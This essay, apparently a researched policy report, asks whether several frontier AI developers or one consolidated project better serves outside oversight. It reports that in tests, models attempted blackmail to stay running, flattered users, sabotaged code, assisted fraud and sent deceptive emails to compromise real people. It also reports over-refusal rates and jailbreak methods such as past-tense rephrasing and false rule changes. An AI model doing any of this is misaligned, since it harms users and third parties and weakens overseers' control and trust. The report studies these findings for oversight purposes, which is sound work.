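# Several frontier AI developers or one project: what each means for oversight

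## What is being compared when people weigh many AI developers against one project?

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Several competing companies now do this work. Some people want to replace them with a single project run by one government or by several together. Others think outsiders can watch each developer more easily when there are several rivals. Here, plurality means several frontier developers that are independent of one another in ownership, staff and decisions. Consolidation means bringing frontier development into one project, whether by merger, law, treaty or state takeover. An overseer is anyone outside a developer who tries to check its conduct: a regulator, legislature, court, evaluator, journalist or the public.

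### The developers and what outsiders can see of them

Three American companies lead in late 2026: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also train large models in the United States. The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, and are some months behind the leaders. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough computing power can run it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades the safety practices of these eight companies and the French company Mistral on 37 indicators. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

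The Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected its evidence in ways that show roughly what an outsider can see. It could read what the companies publish, such as research papers, test results and model cards (the documents that a developer issues with a new model). For much of the rest, it sent the companies a questionnaire about whistleblowing policies, outside testing before release and models used only internally. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied, and the other four did not. The Institute still could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment without the agreement of the company's executives.

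Governments see somewhat more than journalists and the public do. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a US executive order of June 2026 that set up a voluntary 30-day route for developers to give the federal government access to new models before release, under confidentiality rules. What officials learn this way does not reach either group. Sometimes even the developer does not know how its system was used. When interviewers pressed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the company's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system.

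### How the dispute arose

The idea of combining rival AI projects came early, and from inside the industry. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-minded project that came close to AGI first. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI able to do essentially all the intellectual work that people do, though authors define the threshold differently.) In June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Later that year, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). The dispute became public and heated in September 2026. Amodei (2026)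 called on the industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said that companies had to put egos and competition aside (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* why anyone would let the industry police itself, and Gibbons (2026) argued in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies were leading AI policy astray. In October, Ackerman (2026) called for nationalization in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. By the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman wanted the companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

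In its charter, OpenAI promised voluntary consolidation, with no state involved, if another "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI. OpenAI said it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for precautions. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and OpenAI would settle the details case by case. OpenAI would therefore judge whether a rival met the conditions, and the charter gave outsiders no way to enforce the promise.

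People at the company still took it seriously. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an account in which Amodei, before leaving OpenAI, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands that included keeping this "merge-and-assist" clause. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause as part of a structure meant to keep the company's incentives sound. Altman's new statement of principles, *Our principles* (April 2026), omits it, as Desmarais (2026) noted in *OpenAI just changed its principles*. Altman wrote instead that he expects periods in which OpenAI will work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is much weaker, because under it no developer leaves the race. Altman also warned against a future in which a few companies hold all the power. His remedy is to give everyone access to AI, and The Decoder's *Sam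 Altman outlines five principles* pointed out that he did not propose competing providers as the alternative.

### Number, ownership and oversight

People in this debate often argue about different things because they don't separate three choices: how many frontier projects there are, who owns them, and who oversees them. Ackerman wants a different owner. Karpf's complaint is about the overseer and would apply however many companies there were. OpenAI's old clause was about the number of projects.

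Sam Altman's list of possible outcomes mixes choices about how many developers there are, who owns them and who oversees them. In October 2026 The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported on a talk he gave to OpenAI's staff, and The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) summarised it. Altman prefers an international inspectorate, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would audit every frontier developer. This would change the overseer but not the number of developers or their owners. Under the "Demis plan", named after Demis Hassabis, the former head of Google DeepMind, the main companies would merge or route their work through one international consortium modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory that European states fund jointly. This would reduce the number to one and probably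 change the owner too. Under the "Eliezer plan", named after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, one developer builds AI that improves itself, grows overwhelmingly rich and uses its wealth to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips on which rivals train their models. Altman called this outcome terrible. It would produce a single project without any government having decided to create one.

So the number and the owner can vary separately:

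| | Several frontier developers | One project |
|---|---|---|
| **Private owners** | The US industry in late 2026 | The companies merge, or one outgrows the others and cuts off their chips |
| **State owner** | A government takes over the companies but keeps them as separate, competing laboratories | A government puts all frontier work under one command |

A state can own several rivals. The US government has owned two competing designers of nuclear weapons, Los Alamos and Livermore, since 1952. The line between the rows is also blurry, because a government might control AI development without taking ownership of any company. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how the US government might do this through the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. It might compel companies to accept contracts and take control of the supply of computing power,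 which would in practice end frontier training outside its own project. Whether the Act allows this is contested.

The table leaves out oversight because oversight can be strong or weak in any of the four cells. In June 2026 Anthropic released a model called Fable 5, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. Anthropic was a private company with several rivals, yet the government decided what it could release. The Cairo Review takes this as a sign that authority over release now matters more than ownership. It calls the trend "soft nationalization", meaning growing state control over companies that remain privately owned.

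The three choices affect one another, though. If a government owns the only project, its regulators are checking their own employer, and independent oversight falls to the legislature, the courts and the press. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that even without state ownership, having fewer projects will tie each one more closely to the government, because the government's attention is limited (there is only one president, for example).

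The number of projects also depends on which countries are counted. Forethought, a research organisation, asked about one *Western* project, and China's developers would carry on with their own work. If American developers were consolidated into one project, there would still be at least two in the world, but American courts and congressional committees could reach only one of them.

### How independent are the developers?

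Frontier AI developers depend to a considerable degree on the same suppliers, so counting companies overstates how independent they are. Nvidia designs most of the chips they train on, and a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced ones, including those Google designs for itself. A blockade of Taiwan would hit every American developer at once. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which supposedly independent parts fail together from a shared cause.

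Ownership also overlaps. Microsoft holds a large stake in OpenAI and rents computing power to it. Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and rent computing power to it, and Google also competes with it. In the Fable 5 affair, public reporting suggests that Amazon's cloud division alerted US officials to a possible way around the model's safeguards, and the Cairo Review expects cloud companies to become a kind of regulator. A cloud host has technical staff and a close view of the developer, so it can raise an alarm that an outsider could not. But the same few hosts serve several developers, so a government that wanted to pressure all of those developers would need to approach only a few companies. President Trump is reportedly interested in public equity stakes in the leading companies, which would give them a part-owner in common if the idea went ahead.

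Staff also move between developers, taking their habits and assumptions with them. Amodei and the other founders of Anthropic came from OpenAI, and Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported a series of prominent departures from Google DeepMind. The developers' methods were already similar. They all build on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, train it on much the same public text, and then refine it by rewarding good answers. As a result, the developers may well share blind spots.

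Developers' decisions are perhaps the least independent of all. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or dropped a promise to pause unilaterally near a danger threshold, and that some of them now make their conduct depend on what competitors do. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reported that this made many people suspicious of their motives. The three are now planning a joint Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to open around the turn of the year, according to *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”* (龙), an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. It would support independent evaluators who work inside each company. Its founders still disagree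 about whether it should run tests itself or leave them to others.

Even so, the companies are still separate competitors. Altman told the same staff meeting that OpenAI must not lose ground to its competitors, which gives it a strong reason to point out a rival's failings. The American developers seem fairly independent in their motives but much less so in their methods and supplies. The Chinese developers have different owners and a different government from the American ones, but the Cairo Review's account of Chinese "state steering" through registration rules, procurement and the allocation of computing power suggests that they are not very independent of each other.

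### The chance that at least one of them acts

A good part of the case for plurality, and of the case against it, rests on the same piece of arithmetic. Suppose that each of n developers has the same probability p of doing a certain thing, and that what one does has no bearing on the others. Any given developer then fails to do it with probability 1 − p, and all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one does it is what remains:

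1 − (1 − p)^n

If four developers use the same safeguard and each independently has a 50% chance of noticing a dangerous flaw in it, the chance that all four miss it is 0.5^4, or about 6%. The chance that at least one notices is about 94%, compared with 50% for a single project of the same competence.

The same rule applies to bad events, such as a developer recklessly releasing an unsafe model or a thief copying its weights. If each developer has a 5% chance of such an event over some period (p = 0.05), the chance that all four avoid it is 0.95^4, or about 0.81. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore about 0.19, compared with 0.05 for one project. With nine developers, as many as the Future of Life Institute grades, it is about 0.37. Under this rule, having several developers is better when one success is enough, as in catching a flaw, and worse when one failure is enough to cause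 disaster.

These figures assume independence, and shared blind spots would pull the 0.94 back towards 0.5. They also assume that p stays the same when the number of developers changes, which is doubtful. Forethought expects a single project to have more to spend on security but also to attract more serious attacks. On the numbers above, a single project would have to be nearly four times as likely to suffer a theft as each of the four companies before it became the riskier arrangement. On recklessness, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, stresses that the danger depends on how each developer builds and tests its models, so p depends partly on choice and law.

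Four developers provide four chances of finding a flaw in a model only if all four can examine it, whereas a single theft does damage without anyone's cooperation. A developer can test a competitor's released model by paying for access like any other customer. It cannot do this with a model the competitor uses only internally, so only the competitor can look for flaws in that model, however many developers there are.

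## What can an overseer learn by comparing developers?

An overseer who cannot see inside a developer can still compare what it does with what its rivals do. Suppose a regulator wants a company to publish its system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user types anything. The company answers that this would give away its secrets and help people get round its safeguards, and the regulator has no engineers who could judge whether that is true. But Anthropic, one of the three leading developers, publishes its system prompts, according to the Future of Life Institute. This shows that a successful company can publish them, so the company has to offer a narrower reason that is easier to check, perhaps that its products differ from Anthropic's in some way.

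One counterexample is enough to refute a developer's claim that a precaution is impossible, so comparing two developers may be nearly as useful as comparing nine. With only one developer, only its own staff can test such a claim. A rival's example shows that a precaution is possible, but a smaller company might still be unable to afford it. The regulator also has to be confident that the rival does what it says.

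Comparing developers also helps an overseer judge whether a missing precaution is hard to take or has been neglected. If one developer lacks a precaution that its rivals have taken, that developer has probably neglected it. If all of them lack it, the precaution may be very hard, or they may all have neglected it, and looking at more companies won't show which.

Economists call regulation of this kind yardstick competition. Andrei Shleifer worked out the theory in 1985 for local monopolies whose regulator doesn't know how cheaply they could operate. In its simplest form, the regulator sets the price that each of n firms may charge at the average cost of the others:

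price for one firm = (sum of the other firms' costs) / (n − 1)

Because a firm's own costs don't affect its price, it bears the loss if it lets them rise and keeps the saving if it cuts them. This works only if the firms are fairly similar and don't collude. British law protects this kind of comparison. When large water companies in England and Wales want to merge, the competition authority has to consider whether the merger would make it harder for the regulator, Ofwat, to compare the remaining companies.

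### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index is probably the broadest public comparison of AI developers' safety practices. The July 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Seven outside reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded the domains that matched their expertise. The Institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores into an overall score from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

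| Company | Score | Grade | Previous edition | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not graded | F |

(Elsewhere the Institute gives OpenAI a C+, but a C+ starts at 2.3, so the C in its table fits the score better.)

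The evidence behind the grades contains several counterexamples that a regulator could use. Five of the nine companies (all but Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral) have published safety frameworks, which set out the dangers a developer watches for and how it will respond. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing relates to its internal use of models. The disclosure was unflattering, because outside testers finished only after OpenAI had used the model widely inside the company for some time. The other developers could presumably disclose the same information about their own models, so they appear to have chosen not to.

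The index also shows how companies' rankings change over time. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) listed Meta, DeepSeek and xAI among the companies with the worst grades in the previous edition, published in December 2025. Meta has since climbed from sixth to fourth, while xAI has dropped from fourth to seventh. Some of this movement may come from changes in the test, since the Institute added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, and xAI stopped answering the survey.

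The grades depend on what the companies reveal in public or in the voluntary survey, and the Institute assumes that official reports are true because it cannot verify them. A low grade can mean bad practice or just secrecy about good practice. The grades also leave out some important matters, such as how much each company spends on protecting its model weights. Each reviewer decided how much each indicator should count within a domain. Since the Institute keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential, readers can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or a split between B and D.

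The publisher, the Future of Life Institute, also takes a side in the political argument. In early 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. One of the index's indicators gives companies credit for endorsing a call the Institute organised in 2025 to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. Another gives credit for answering the Institute's own survey. A company can therefore lose marks over a political disagreement. This matters less for the regulator in the example above, because whether Anthropic publishes its system prompts doesn't depend on how anyone weights the indicators.

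### Conflicting accounts of AI-driven research

An overseer can also compare developers' accounts to test claims of fact. For example, an overseer would want to know whether AI is already speeding up AI development, since capabilities could then advance faster than anyone can check them. Developers know the most about this, and in the autumn of 2026 they gave differing accounts.

In October Google DeepMind reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). AI wrote more than 75% of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In a November 29 interview reported in the same article, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement,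 meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in its growing capabilities. Both statements could be true, since AI might help with many steps without much shortening the whole process. But a company has reason to sound calm in a safety report and to emphasize speed when it talks about its products.

OpenAI published a different kind of evidence. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), its chief scientist disclosed the company's record of pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text that it has not seen. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

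L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(each token, given those before it)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. According to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If the loss uses natural logarithms, a model at 0.99 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens (e^0.99), and a model at 0.76 as if it were choosing among about 2.1.

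Two days later, the independent evaluator METR analysed the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The analysis covered 13 models that OpenAI had tested on a fixed sample of its own code. METR fitted one straight line to the results up to February 2026 and another to the later results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year along the first line and about 0.156 a year along the second, roughly seven times as fast.

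An overseer who had read only Google DeepMind's October report would have concluded that AI was not yet speeding up research much, and that rules for automated research could wait. One who had seen only OpenAI's record and METR's analysis might well have concluded that AI was already transforming research and that rules were overdue. An overseer with evidence from both companies has to ask whether they really differ or just measured different things. Google DeepMind assessed its whole research process, whereas OpenAI measured one product of its research.

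An overseer also can't tell from OpenAI's curve why it bent. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, offered a more mundane explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem and then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. The record appears to fit this explanation. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining had hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later.

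Splitting an industry trend by company can also change how it is interpreted. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist recently split the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, by company. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Many people had attributed the later speed-up to AI agents helping with research, but nostalgebraist suggested that Anthropic might just have got the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did. Someone who saw only the industry's leading score could not have told these two explanations apart.

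Rivals' curves would also be a good test of gw's catch-up explanation, which would look weaker if a developer that had no trouble with pretraining showed the same bend in early 2026. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their figures, and four days later Anthropic did. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that Anthropic was "responding in kind". OpenAI's disclosure had made its rivals' silence more conspicuous, which is another benefit of having several developers. But Pachocki acknowledged that the figures also show competitors where OpenAI stands, a drawback that a single project would not face.

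Absolute loss is hard to compare across companies. Mowshowitz pointed out that developers divide text into tokens differently and use different data, both of which change the score. Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Lorica observed in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. OpenAI's loss also breaks its earlier trend, while two broader capability indices do not. METR's researchers suggested on December 5 that this may be because models differ in how well they use longer outputs (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). For now, an overseer can learn more from the trend in each company's loss than from its absolute level.

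### When every developer falls short

A ranking doesn't show whether the company at the top is good enough. Of the eight companies the Future of Life Institute graded in both editions, four got worse and only one improved, yet the same three stayed on top. Someone who read only the ranking would have noticed Meta overtaking xAI but missed the general decline, which included weaker promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a voluntary safety system that was weakening before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

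The Institute partly avoids this problem because it asked its reviewers to grade against absolute standards, so its table can show that every company is doing badly on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI at least as capable as people. The highest grade in that domain is a D+, and six companies failed. (The accompanying text says that no company exceeds a C-, which is true but makes the results sound better than they are.) One reviewer also warned of "safety-washing", in which companies advertise their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences on the largest risks are marginal.

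When every company falls short, comparison can even give them an excuse. For the flagship models in the index, no company ran human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments that measure how much a model helps people cause harm. Almost none obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. A developer under pressure to do either can answer that its rivals don't. An overseer can sometimes counter this with a past example. Anthropic ran an uplift trial with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, so such trials are possible.

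If the three leading developers adopt common standards through the joint authority they are planning, they will differ less, and overseers will have fewer counterexamples. This would be a mild form of the collusion that undermines yardstick competition, although a common standard might be higher than what each company would choose alone.

Absolute standards are also hard to maintain. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that many models now score highly on routine cybersecurity tests, so the tests no longer measure their abilities properly. Harder tests are expensive to build, and some outside testers get only days with a model before its release. These testers also depend on developers to grant access voluntarily, so, as the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios, "you have to stay on their good side."

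### What would a single project leave to compare?

Overseers could still compare a single project with its own past. For some purposes this is the cleanest comparison available, because the project can use the same test data and method for each model. But if the project got stuck for two years on a problem that others could have solved, its record would show slow progress without any sign that faster progress had been possible.

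If the American companies merged, overseers could still compare the merged project with foreign ones, but the comparison would probably flatter it. The best of the remaining companies in the index would be Z.ai, with a D-, so an American project no more careful than Meta is now would rank first. Outsiders could still test the Chinese developers' models using their published weights, but would learn little from them about how the companies make decisions. An international project that included China would remove even this comparison. Rival teams inside a project could provide some of the missing comparison, provided that overseers saw each team's results separately.

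An overseer of a single project would still have fixed standards, which can be applied without a second developer for comparison. California's SB 53 already puts duties on developers whatever their competitors do, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 2027. But whoever writes the standards needs to know what is feasible. Regulators could start from what the present developers do. As methods changed, they would increasingly have to ask the project itself which new precautions were possible, and they would have no rival's practice to check the answer against.

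Greater access could make up for much of this. Engineers with a legal right to see everything inside one project would learn more about it than the Future of Life Institute can about nine companies from public documents and a survey that four of them did not answer. Overseers would need to secure that right before consolidation, while they could still point to rivals that allowed more inspection than the project wanted to.

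## Do independent developers catch each other's mistakes?

Every developer tests its models before release, but the people who design the tests share many assumptions with the people who trained the model. If nobody at a company imagined that its model might encourage a user's delusions, nobody trained the model against it or tested for it. A rival's testers start with different worries. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, Anthropic swapped tests with OpenAI in 2025 partly because there are too many possible tests for any single team to explore. A rival will also look for things that the maker would rather not find, such as a loyalty that someone at the company has secretly trained into the model.

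Most outsiders lack the means to test a frontier model well. A rival developer employs people who build such models, has enough chips to run thousands of long tests, and may win customers if it finds a flaw. Anthropic and OpenAI are also giving more work to independent evaluators, but Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported doubts about the science behind these evaluators' tests and about the evaluators' independence. A rival doesn't depend on the goodwill of the company it tests, but it profits from making that company look bad, so an overseer should ask for the prompts and answers and have someone else rerun the prompts.

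### The 2025 exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem before they answer. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models themselves that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI's testers used Claude through its public programming interface, so they could see what the models wrote but not their weights or training data.

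The largest differences concerned misuse. Anthropic used Claude-based agents to hold thousands of simulated conversations with the models, and ran 50 longer investigations of each model, each lasting about 100 turns. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini gave detailed help with simulated requests about drug synthesis, bioweapons and terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request, according to a summary of Anthropic's *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. It was much harder to get such help from the Claude models and o3. Anthropic wrote that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were "more permissive than we would expect", in a passage quoted in heise online's *Jailbreak or drug lab?*

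The two companies' models shared some faults. All of them were sometimes sycophantic, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily, and some, most often Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1, endorsed the delusions of simulated users. Every model would also attempt blackmail to stay in operation when a scenario gave it a clear opportunity and a strong incentive.

The two companies' tests disagreed about whose models refused more. In Anthropic's extreme edge cases, o3 wrongly refused about 4% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 less than 1%. But when OpenAI asked factual questions with web browsing switched off, the Claude models refused as many as 70% of them. On questions about real people, o3 refused far less often than Claude and gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but it also made up more false ones. The ranking of the two would therefore depend on whether an evaluator counted only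 false answers or only correct ones.

OpenAI's mathematics tutor test shows most clearly what a second developer can add. OpenAI told each model to guide a student without giving away the answer, then tried to talk it out of this rule. The two best performers, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3, had different weaknesses. Sonnet tended to believe claims that the rules had changed during the conversation, while o3 gave in to appeals to authority or kindness. A company that knew only its own model's weakness might not think to test for the other. But the hardest prompt, from someone claiming to be a fellow tutor evaluating the lesson, fooled all but one of the models.

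Anthropic seems to have learned more about its own models than OpenAI did. It found that o3 was better aligned than Claude Opus 4, then its flagship, on most of the dimensions it tested. It also learned from OpenAI that Claude was vulnerable to harmful questions rephrased in the past tense. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic identified "generally align with our own active research priorities". It already knew about the false answers, since its own earlier documentation reported that o3 answered 51% of the questions in a factual quiz called SimpleQA wrongly, and o4-mini 79%. It did welcome tests in areas it had covered less, such as bizarre behaviour.

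The scores need careful reading. Claude appeared to resist one set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's training) slightly less well than OpenAI's reasoning models, but OpenAI's staff read the answers and concluded that errors by the automatic grader explained most of the gap. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to grade the conversations, and the set-up of some of Anthropic's tests put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. The exchange is evidence that rivals can find flaws in each other's products, but all the models were already public, so it isn't evidence that rivals can find flaws in time to stop a release.

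### Attempts to repeat the exchange

Anthropic and OpenAI have not published a second exchange, though The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported in September 2026 that they came close to agreeing on one. Earlier that year, the companies and their lawyers had discussed a binding agreement to look for vulnerabilities and dangers in each other's models. According to Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, it would have covered models already on sale but not unreleased ones, and both sides promised not to keep the other's data. The companies then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), which relies on second-hand reporting.

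Ehsan suggests that such deals are fragile partly because a tester learns where its rival's model fails and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation (distillation). There was already some mistrust on this point. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) mentions that Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude in a separate dispute soon after the 2025 tests. Elon Musk, who has proposed something similar, argued that a company that releases a model after a rival's written warning will have a hard time in court. That would make a rival's warning more effective, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to avoid receiving one. Ehsan concludes that only a rule binding every developer would work. That seems plausible, since the first company to volunteer takes these risks alone.

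Competition law may be less of an obstacle. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company saw no need for an antitrust waiver to cooperate on safety (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). Two senators have nevertheless proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data.

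Developers also test rivals' released models without any agreement to do so. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists Petri, a free tool in which AI agents build test environments for other models, and a study that ran more than 300,000 queries on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, July 2026) describes experiments in which models from several developers sabotaged code and assisted fraud. The team included staff from Anthropic and from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body.

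During that institute's cybersecurity tests in July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 actions to try to compromise real people and organisations, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. Mythos took 17 of the actions, though the researchers traced all 19 to a few connected behaviours. So a capable outsider can find serious flaws without being a frontier developer, and this one found similar flaws in two competing companies' models.

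### How much does a shared blind spot cost?

Processor makers overlooked the same security flaw for about two decades. In January 2018 researchers disclosed the flaw, called Spectre, in chips from Intel, AMD and Arm. The three companies competed and designed their chips separately, but all had adopted the same technique for speed, in which the processor guesses what it will have to do next. These guesses could leak secrets. The people who found the flaw were academics, independent researchers and a Google team that looks for weaknesses in other companies' products.

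The rule for the chance that at least one of n developers catches a flaw needs only a small change to allow for this. Suppose that a share s of flaws is invisible to every developer, and that each developer independently catches any other flaw with probability p. The share of flaws that at least one of them catches is then

(1 − s) × [1 − (1 − p)^n]

With four developers and p = 0.5, the part in square brackets is about 0.94. If 30% of flaws are invisible to all, the result is 0.7 × 0.94, or about 66%. (Each developer alone now catches only 35% of all flaws. If each still caught half of them, it would have to catch 71% of the visible ones, and the four together would catch about 70%.)

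| Flaws invisible to all | One developer | Two | Four | Nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% | 94% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 45% | 68% | 84% | 90% |
| 30% | 35% | 53% | 66% | 70% |
| 50% | 25% | 38% | 47% | 50% |

With a 30% blind spot, going from four developers to nine adds only about four percentage points. Shrinking the blind spot from 30% to 10% adds 18 points without any new developers. An overseer should therefore care more about how differently the developers work than about how many there are, at least once there are three or four.

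We can't tell the size of the blind spot from the developers' records. If two testers work independently and find 20 flaws each, 10 of them the same, then each has caught about half of the flaws. That implies about 40 in all, with 10 still undiscovered. But this estimate covers only flaws that the testers were able to see. If both had found the same 20, the estimate would be that none remained, even if they had missed others because they had the same blind spots. So OpenAI's comment that Anthropic's findings matched its own priorities may mean either that the two companies had found most of the problems or that they were looking in the same places.

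### An experiment with 27 programs

Software engineers have studied this problem for decades through N-version programming, a method intended to make software reliable. Separate teams write N programs from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the majority answer is used. The gain in reliability is very large if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

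Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran all the versions on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two versions failed together, which is roughly ten times as often as if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight versions failed together.

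*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examined the code behind failures in programs that students had written independently. Different mistakes often caused failures on the same inputs, because some parts of the problem were harder than others. Keeping AI developers apart, with no shared staff or suppliers, would therefore not make their failures independent.

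Proponents of the method attacked the result. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson stressed that they had tested one assumption, that the programs' failures were statistically independent. They had not shown that extra versions were useless. An average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while an average pair failed together on about 13. A second program therefore helped a great deal, though far less than it would have if failures were independent, when a pair would have failed together on fewer than one input in a million.

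When failures are very rare, nobody can measure how far they fall short of being independent. Butler and Finelli pointed out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot establish independence among programs that almost never fail, because there are too few failures to count. Checking a failure rate of one in a billion hours would take more than 100,000 years on one machine. The AI failures that worry people most are of this kind, so any claim that having several developers makes a catastrophe a thousand times less likely will rest on assumption.

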